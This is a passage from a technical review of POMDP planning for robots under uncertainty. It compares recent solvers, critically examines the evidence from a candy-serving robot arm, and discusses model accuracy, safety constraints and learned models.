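In the hazard example, going straight on was worth −3.2, the detour −2 and looking −1.64. If each plan is treated as one action and the reference policy gives all three the same probability, then with *η* at 1 the new policy looks with probability 0.52, takes the detour with probability 0.37 and goes straight on with probability 0.11. With *η* at 10, it looks with probability 0.97. If the reference policy instead looks only 1 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two, the new policy with *η* at 1 looks only about 2 per cent of the time, even though looking is the best action. The new policy can never take an action that the reference policy never takes.

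The method therefore solves a slightly different problem from the original POMDP, and its solution can be poor if the reference policy is poor. Kim and Kurniawati address this in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) with a solver, PORPP, that repeatedly uses its latest policy as the next reference. They prove that the exact version of this procedure converges to the solution of the original POMDP. The gradual updates also make the solver less sensitive to a few large sampling errors, because the loss depends on the average error rather than the largest.

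They tested PORPP in simulation, with 100 runs for each setting. In a three-dimensional maze that takes about 100 steps to cross, PORPP succeeded in 88 per cent of runs with 10 seconds of planning time. An earlier solver that kept the same reference policy succeeded in 30 per cent, and POMCP in 13 per cent. In a helicopter rescue of about 150 steps with changing no-fly zones, PORPP succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, the earlier solver in 22 per cent and POMCP in none. The comparison with POMCP is not entirely fair, because POMCP chose among 16 straight-line macro-actions while PORPP was given paths that already avoided obstacles. The earlier solver was given the same kind of paths as PORPP, so its results are better evidence that updating the reference policy helps.

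### Faster hardware

PORPP's formula also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of identical calculations at once. In an ordinary solver, parallel simulations repeatedly wait for each other while the solver compares actions. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati present VOPP, which avoids most of this waiting and runs up to 60,000 simulations together. They compared it with HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT, on a task with two rovers and 625 joint actions. VOPP earned an average reward of 50.0 with 0.05 seconds of planning per step, while HyP-DESPOT earned 47.9 with one second. On this basis, they claim that VOPP is at least 20 times more efficient.

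They also report that VOPP beats sequential solvers that have 1,000 times as long to plan. This is clear for POMCP but less clear for DESPOT, which earned 27.9 ± 4.8 in 10 seconds, while VOPP earned 31.1 ± 2.6 in 0.01 seconds. VOPP still performed well on a larger version with 3,025 actions, but it could not be compared with the other solvers because they crashed. VOPP does not solve the problem of continuous actions, because the user must choose a fixed set of samples beforehand.

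Other groups have achieved similar speeds without a reference policy. In *Vec-QMDP*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto, built a driving planner that uses an ordinary processor's parallel instructions. It builds search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than Hi-Drive, a sequential POMDP planner. They argue that GPU solvers such as VOPP slow down when simulated futures require different calculations, for example when the car yields in one and overtakes in another, though they did not test VOPP.

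The extra speed improved the driving only a little. On the hardest set of simulated traffic scenes, with the other vehicles replaying recorded movements, Vec-QMDP scored 82.84 after 14 milliseconds of planning, while Hi-Drive scored 81.22 after 503 milliseconds. Vec-QMDP simplifies the problem considerably. It has nine macro-actions of two seconds each and looks eight seconds ahead, so there are only 6,561 (9⁴) possible sequences. It also assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action, so, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, it can't fully plan to gather information.

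### Very long horizons with ROP-RAS3

ROP-RAS3, which Liang and colleagues describe, is the most ambitious of the new solvers for long horizons. It generates its macro-actions while it plans. To make one, it draws a possible current state from the belief and chooses a target, such as the goal or a landmark where the robot can determine its position. A motion planner then finds an obstacle-free path between them, which becomes the macro-action. In one version, the solver chooses landmarks more often, and the goal less often, when the belief is uncertain.

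Liang and colleagues ran each method 30 times per test. In Maze2D, the robot needs at least 100 steps and does not know which of two places it started from. Random3D is a three-dimensional space with randomly placed obstacles and danger zones. The ranges cover two ways of choosing targets.

| Method | Maze2D: success | Random3D, 100 obstacles: success | Random3D, 400 obstacles: success |
|---|---|---|---|
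| ROP-RAS3 | 80–90% | 63–67% | 47–57% |
| POMCP with the same kind of macro-actions | 0% | 13% | 7–10% |
| Motion plans with no POMDP planning | 43–50% | 7–30% | 13–43% |
| POMCP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAGIC and RMAG (DESPOT with learned macro-actions) | 0% | not tested | not tested |

In Maze2D, POMCP failed every time even with macro-actions from the same source, so ROP-RAS3's search method must have contributed to its success. The results are weaker in Random3D, where ROP-RAS3 failed in at least a third of the runs and its average reward was often close to zero or negative. On the map with 400 obstacles, its better version succeeded 17 times out of 30, while following motion plans succeeded up to 13 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The motion plans may have done better on this map than on the one with 100 obstacles because it had fewer danger zones.

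ROP-RAS3 also handled a seven-jointed arm with continuous actions, whereas GPS-ABT was limited to four dimensions. The arm had to clear objects from a crowded shelf and move a can, which takes at least 300 steps even without uncertainty. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for POMCP with the same kind of macro-actions, but needed about 9 seconds per round of planning. It considers only the movements that the motion planner proposes, so it does not search all seven dimensions freely.

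Unlike PORPP, it keeps its reference policy fixed, so it solves the modified problem rather than the original and depends heavily on sensible targets. When Liang and colleagues replaced the chosen targets in Maze2D with random points, success fell to 13 per cent, even with three times the planning time. They also prove that a simplified version's estimates become accurate at a rate that depends on the number of actions sampled, not the number that exist, but this result, too, is for the modified problem.

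Researchers outside the group do not consider the problem of large action spaces solved. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) calls continuous actions in many dimensions a substantial challenge, and *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* calls better solvers for continuous actions an active area of research.

### The parallel with motion planning

Motion planning, in its basic form, is the problem of finding a collision-free path when the robot's position and surroundings are known. It also once seemed too hard for complicated robots, until sampling made it practical. Kurniawati compares the histories of the two fields:

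| Development | Motion planning | POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| A useful way to represent the problem | Configuration space, in which one point describes the robot's whole position (1979) | Values as sets of straight-line functions, the basis of α-vectors (1971) |
| A fast basic operation | Quick collision checks (1990s) | Backups at single beliefs (2001) |
| Sampling combined with older methods | Random moves to escape dead ends (1990) | Single-belief backups alternating with full ones (2001) |
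| Sampling to prepare for many situations | Roadmaps of the free space (1996) | PBVI (2003) |
| Sampling for the present situation only | Planners for one start and one goal (1997) | POMCP (2010) |

By these dates, POMDP solvers reached the last two stages 7 and 13 years after motion planners. This similar development does not show that POMDPs will become as widely used as motion planners. A program can check fairly easily whether a path hits anything, while judging a POMDP policy requires many simulations and a trustworthy model.

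ROP-RAS3 joins the two lines of work by running a motion planner inside a POMDP solver. The 2011 milestone method had already done this offline, but motion planners at the time took from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds to find one path, which was too slow for planning between actions. ROP-RAS3 uses a planner called VAMP, which checks many points along a path at once and can find tens of thousands of paths per second.

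## How strong is the evidence from physical robots, and where do the models come from?

Most of the results so far come from simulation. Kurniawati's main evidence from a physical robot is an arm that scooped candy at two robotics conferences in 2018, SIMPAR and ICRA. *POMDP-Based Candy Server* (Hoerger, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. Kurniawati co-wrote that paper, so this evidence comes from her own group.

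### Seven days of serving candy

A visitor put a cup anywhere on a table. The six-joint arm had to pick up the cup, fill it from a box of candy and put it back without spilling. A depth camera on the robot's head located the cup with an average error of about 3 cm, roughly the cup's radius. The team could have reduced the error by calibrating the camera's position, but this is tedious, so they relied on the planner to compensate for the error.

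They divided the task into four POMDPs: picking up the cup, moving it above the candy, scooping, and putting it down. ABT, the online solver that reuses its belief tree, solved all four. The robot had 15 basic actions: turning each joint slightly in either direction, opening the gripper, closing it, and scanning the table. ABT planned the next action while the arm was carrying out the current one, which kept the pause between steps below 0.1 seconds.

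The robot made about 150 attempts over the seven days, and about 98 per cent succeeded. Afterwards the team improved the system slightly and tested how well it picked up the cup:

| Planner | Conditions | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABT | Stationary cup, no obstacles | 20 | 20 |
| ABT | Cup moved twice | 20 | 19 |
| ABT | Cup moved four times | 20 | 20 |
| ABT | Cup moved six times | 20 | 18 |
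| ABT | One obstacle | 20 | 19 |
| ABT | Three obstacles | 20 | 19 |
| ABT without macro-actions | Cup moved once | 5 | 0 |
| RRTConnect | Stationary cup, no obstacles | 20 | 7 |

The robot depended on two hand-designed macro-actions. One scans the table and moves the gripper close to the cup. The other tries to grasp the cup and scans again if the grasp fails. With only the basic actions, the robot never scanned again after a failed grasp, because ABT could not plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit.

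This qualifies Kurniawati's argument that a POMDP policy gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. An optimal policy would, but ABT found the useful sequence only after people had written it down, although the solver still chose when to use it.

### What the 35 per cent measures

Kurniawati reports a 100 per cent success rate for the POMDP strategies and 35 per cent for strategies that ignored uncertainty. She gives these figures while discussing the ICRA demonstration, but they come from later tests with a stationary cup and no obstacles. The 35 per cent is for RRTConnect, a standard motion planner. It planned one path to the most likely position of the cup, and the robot tried to grasp the cup there.

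The difference is too large to be due to chance. With 20 runs each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rate are about 83 to 100 per cent for ABT and 15 to 59 per cent for RRTConnect. But the methods differed in more than their treatment of uncertainty. Hoerger and colleagues counted a POMDP run as a success if the robot missed the cup, recovered and picked it up later, whereas RRTConnect's path included only one attempt.

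If a simple program rescanned and retried after every failure, and each attempt had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, it would succeed 58 per cent of the time within two attempts, 73 per cent within three and 88 per cent within five. The real figures might be lower, since a failed grasp can knock the cup over and a badly calibrated camera may cause the same error each time. We can't tell how much of the gap between 35 and 100 per cent retrying would close.

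A fairer baseline would have the same camera and the same chance to scan and retry, but no planning over beliefs. A second useful baseline is QMDP, a shortcut that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) describe in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. It chooses the action *a* with the highest

$$\sum_{s} b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

where *Q*MDP(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s* if the robot can always see its state. QMDP uses the belief but, like the driving planner Vec-QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it sees no reason to pay for information. In the earlier hazard example, looking was worth −1.64. If the robot could also stand still at no cost, QMDP would value that at −0.64, because it expects to know its position a moment later. It would then stand still forever.

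If a full POMDP planner beats QMDP, the difference shows the value of planning to gather information. Lauri and colleagues describe a robot hand that pushed an object and felt for it with touch sensors, and that did better with a full POMDP solution than with QMDP. This result supports Kurniawati's argument more directly than the 35 per cent figure does.

The candy robot also sometimes nudged the cup before gripping it, which a scan-and-retry program would not do. Hoerger and colleagues explain the nudging as a way to reduce uncertainty about the cup's position relative to the hand. They show it on video but did not measure how much it helped. They also did not test RRTConnect among obstacles, where Kurniawati expects POMDPs to help most.

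### When a POMDP suits the task

Lauri and colleagues cover a much wider range of robotics applications, including navigation, driving, manipulation and teams of robots. Their survey suggests that a POMDP is most useful when a robot has to act to get information it needs. Traditional factories largely avoid this problem by modelling the whole task exactly, but that isn't possible when a robot works with unfamiliar objects or around people whose intentions it can't observe.

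In one example, a planner for a car at an intersection inferred each driver's most likely intention and simulated a fixed set of responses. Because it could not plan to gather information, it did not perform well when the car needed to find out another driver's intention before moving.

Many robots in the survey use a POMDP for only part of the task. In autonomous driving, the POMDP is typically used to decide whether to overtake or change lanes, while ordinary controllers handle steering and acceleration. PLGRIM, a system for exploring unknown environments in an underground DARPA competition, used POMCP to plan nearby movements and QMDP to plan its overall route. Later work stopped using QMDP for the overall route. The candy robot is unusual because a POMDP solver planned its individual joint movements.

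### How accurate does the model have to be?

Kurniawati answers three doubts about POMDPs: that the models are hard to specify, that the gain is unclear, and that the Markov assumption is too restrictive. She argues that the gain is robustness, and that the Markov assumption is not too restrictive because the belief already sums up the robot's history.

The candy robot shows how the Markov assumption can still cause problems. Its model treated the error in each scan as a new random draw. But an error in the camera's position affects every scan, and Hoerger and colleagues found that sunlight and the sensor's temperature also reduced accuracy. If several scans share the same error, the robot's estimate of the cup's position becomes more certain without becoming more accurate.

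Kurniawati says that a model's states, actions and observations are generally easy to define, while its transition, observation and reward functions are harder. Engineers can estimate the likely errors conservatively, learn them from data, or combine the two. Rewards are harder to set if they have to guide the solver's search as well as express what is desirable.

In the picking problem, the candy robot received a reward of 1,750 for a successful grasp and 1,000 for lifting the cup to the right place. It lost 250 for a collision, 100 for a failed grasp, 50 for a scan and 3 for each movement. Three more penalties guided the search, including one of 700 if the robot did not reopen its gripper after missing the cup. Hoerger and colleagues found that the exact values made little difference, but the proportions between them determined the robot's behaviour and could require hand-tuning.

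Kurniawati also argues that most robots don't need an accurate model. The candy robot's model was rough. In it, for instance, the grasp sensor was right 90 per cent of the time and the gripper always opened and closed correctly. But the team did not compare it with better or worse models, so we can't tell from the robot's success how rough a model can be and still work.

Her other evidence is QMDP-Net, a neural network that learns a model and a policy together. The models it learns often differ from the true ones, yet the policies work well, which shows that some errors are harmless. However, QMDP-Net is trained to act well, so training tends to remove the errors that lead to bad actions. Probabilities guessed by an engineer are not corrected in this way. Lauri and colleagues are less optimistic than Kurniawati. They say that planning requires accurate models but that these are difficult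 to obtain, for example for soft robots and heavy hydraulic machines.

The tiger problem shows how a wrong model can turn a good policy into a bad one. An agent that believes its hearing is right 85 per cent of the time opens one door once it has heard two more noises from behind the other. If its hearing is right only 65 per cent of the time, the tiger is behind the opened door in about 22 per cent of cases. Opening the door then loses 14.7 points on average, instead of gaining the 6.7 the agent expected. Ignoring the points lost by listening, opening breaks even at an accuracy of about 76 per cent, so the policy can tolerate an error of about nine percentage points.

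Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) give a general method for this calculation in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. The user supplies a policy and the lowest acceptable value, and the algorithm finds how far the observation probabilities can be wrong before the policy's value might fall below that minimum. The worst possible value never rises as the permitted error grows, so the algorithm can find the answer by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it.

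One version of the method assumes the error stays fixed, as with a sensor that is always less accurate than expected. The other allows the error to change with the robot's history, which is more pessimistic but faster to compute. The method handled problems with tens of thousands of states, though it does not cover errors in the transition function. Engineers can use a tool like this to check whether a rough sensor model is good enough for a particular policy.

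### Robustness without a safety guarantee

The robustness that Kurniawati describes comes from maximising expected reward. A collision carries a finite penalty, which other rewards can outweigh. Suppose an attempt by the candy robot could end only in a grasp, with a reward of 1,750, or a collision, with a penalty of 250. The attempt would have a higher expected reward than doing nothing at any collision probability below 87.5 per cent. A larger penalty would make the robot more careful, but it would not directly limit how often the robot fails.

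A chance-constrained planner takes that limit as an input. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure}) \le \alpha$$

where *α* is the highest acceptable probability of failure. If *α* is 0.01, the planner must reject any policy that fails more than once in a hundred runs on average, however high its reward.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that using one belief tree to stay safe, gather information and reach a goal creates a conflict. Safety needs quick reactions and therefore short time steps, while the other two require planning far ahead. Vahs et al. use a separate controller for each job. The safety controller works on the belief and limits the probability of entering an unsafe area over a fixed period.

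It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampled errors to bound the next one. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the next one will be no larger than the largest of 19 earlier ones. A 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 samples.

Vahs and colleagues tested the system on a space-robotics platform, where the robot did not know its starting position and located itself by bumping into walls. They report better safety and task success than the leading constrained POMDP solvers. But a safety-constrained POMDP policy that is safe in the model may not be safe in reality, as Lauri and colleagues point out.

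Other, risk-averse planners give more weight to bad outcomes. *POMDPPlanners*, a software package by Pariente and Indelman (2025), includes several that use conditional value at risk, the average result across the worst cases (the worst 10 per cent, for example). The package also counts safety violations, but its developers warn that a robot with no collisions may never have moved, so a safety figure means little without the success rate.

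### Learning the model or the policy

Kurniawati treats learning and POMDP planning as closely related. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from rewards without initially knowing the transition function, the reward function or both. A POMDP can represent these unknowns as part of the hidden state. For example, if a robot doesn't know how often its wheels slip, its belief can cover both its position and the slip rate. The solver can then work out when it is worth trying an action to learn more. But a simple version of this method often produces a POMDP too large for current solvers.

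In *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), Nguyen, Katt and colleagues simplified the learning problem by having the robot learn only what it didn't already know. A wheeled robot had to bring three tools to a person in an unknown order. It had a simulator of its own movements, so it only had to learn the person's behaviour, starting with all six orders equally likely. At first it fetched all three tools before delivering any. By the third episode it brought each tool as the person needed it, which was the best strategy. In a harder task with two people who worked at different speeds, it came close to the best performance within ten episodes.

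In simulation, DreamerV2, a method that learns its own model of the world, needed about 1,000 episodes to match what their robot achieved in five. Much of this advantage came from prior knowledge, since the correct order was among the six that the robot considered from the start. That knowledge did not have to be fully accurate. In another simulation, the robot's initial sensor model assumed 50 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 85 per cent, yet the robot still learned much faster than its competitors. This is better evidence for rough models than the candy robot provides, but this robot could correct its model as it learned.

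A language model can also write the POMDP model. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model ten human demonstrations and a description of the possible states, actions and observations. It wrote the POMDP's functions as short programs and revised them when they didn't fit the data. In simulation, planning with these programs matched or beat asking the language model for each action directly, a method that often got stuck in endless loops. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current one might do better.

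They also tested the method on a four-legged Spot robot that had to find an apple. The language model inferred from the demonstrations that the apple was always on a certain type of furniture, so the robot searched more efficiently than it did with a simpler planner that treated every location as equally likely. The simpler planner still found the apple in all 10 runs in a small room and in 8 of 10 in a large lobby, so the main gain was in speed.

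The method scores a program by the share of recorded events that are possible under that program, regardless of how probable it makes them. This is a particular weakness for POMDPs. In the tiger problem, a program with 65 per cent hearing accuracy would score as well as one with 85 per cent, although the best policies are quite different. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours overly broad distributions. Their method also requires the true states after each episode, which were easy to obtain with an apple but would often be difficult to obtain elsewhere.

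A robot can also learn a policy directly, without an explicit model. People then don't need to specify the probability of a camera image, and the robot can act quickly because it doesn't search. Nguyen and colleagues' planner needed about 2.5 seconds per action, and they suggest training a neural network to imitate it. Lauri and colleagues describe a grasping system that trained a network to imitate the planner DESPOT, and the network also worked on objects it had not seen in training. Vahs and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their information-gathering controller because there is no straightforward way to design one by hand.

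In 2022, Kurniawati reported that networks with the structure of a POMDP built in generalised better than networks that learned a policy or value function without a model. The newer experiments do not show whether this still holds. Curtis and colleagues compared their method with a policy copied from demonstrations, but that policy was a lookup table built from ten examples, a far weaker baseline than a large neural network trained on many robots' experience. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, a network with memory and no prior model eventually learned both delivery tasks, and more reliably than the other learners. Where simulated practice is fast and realistic, needing thousands of episodes may be less of a drawback than having to build a model.
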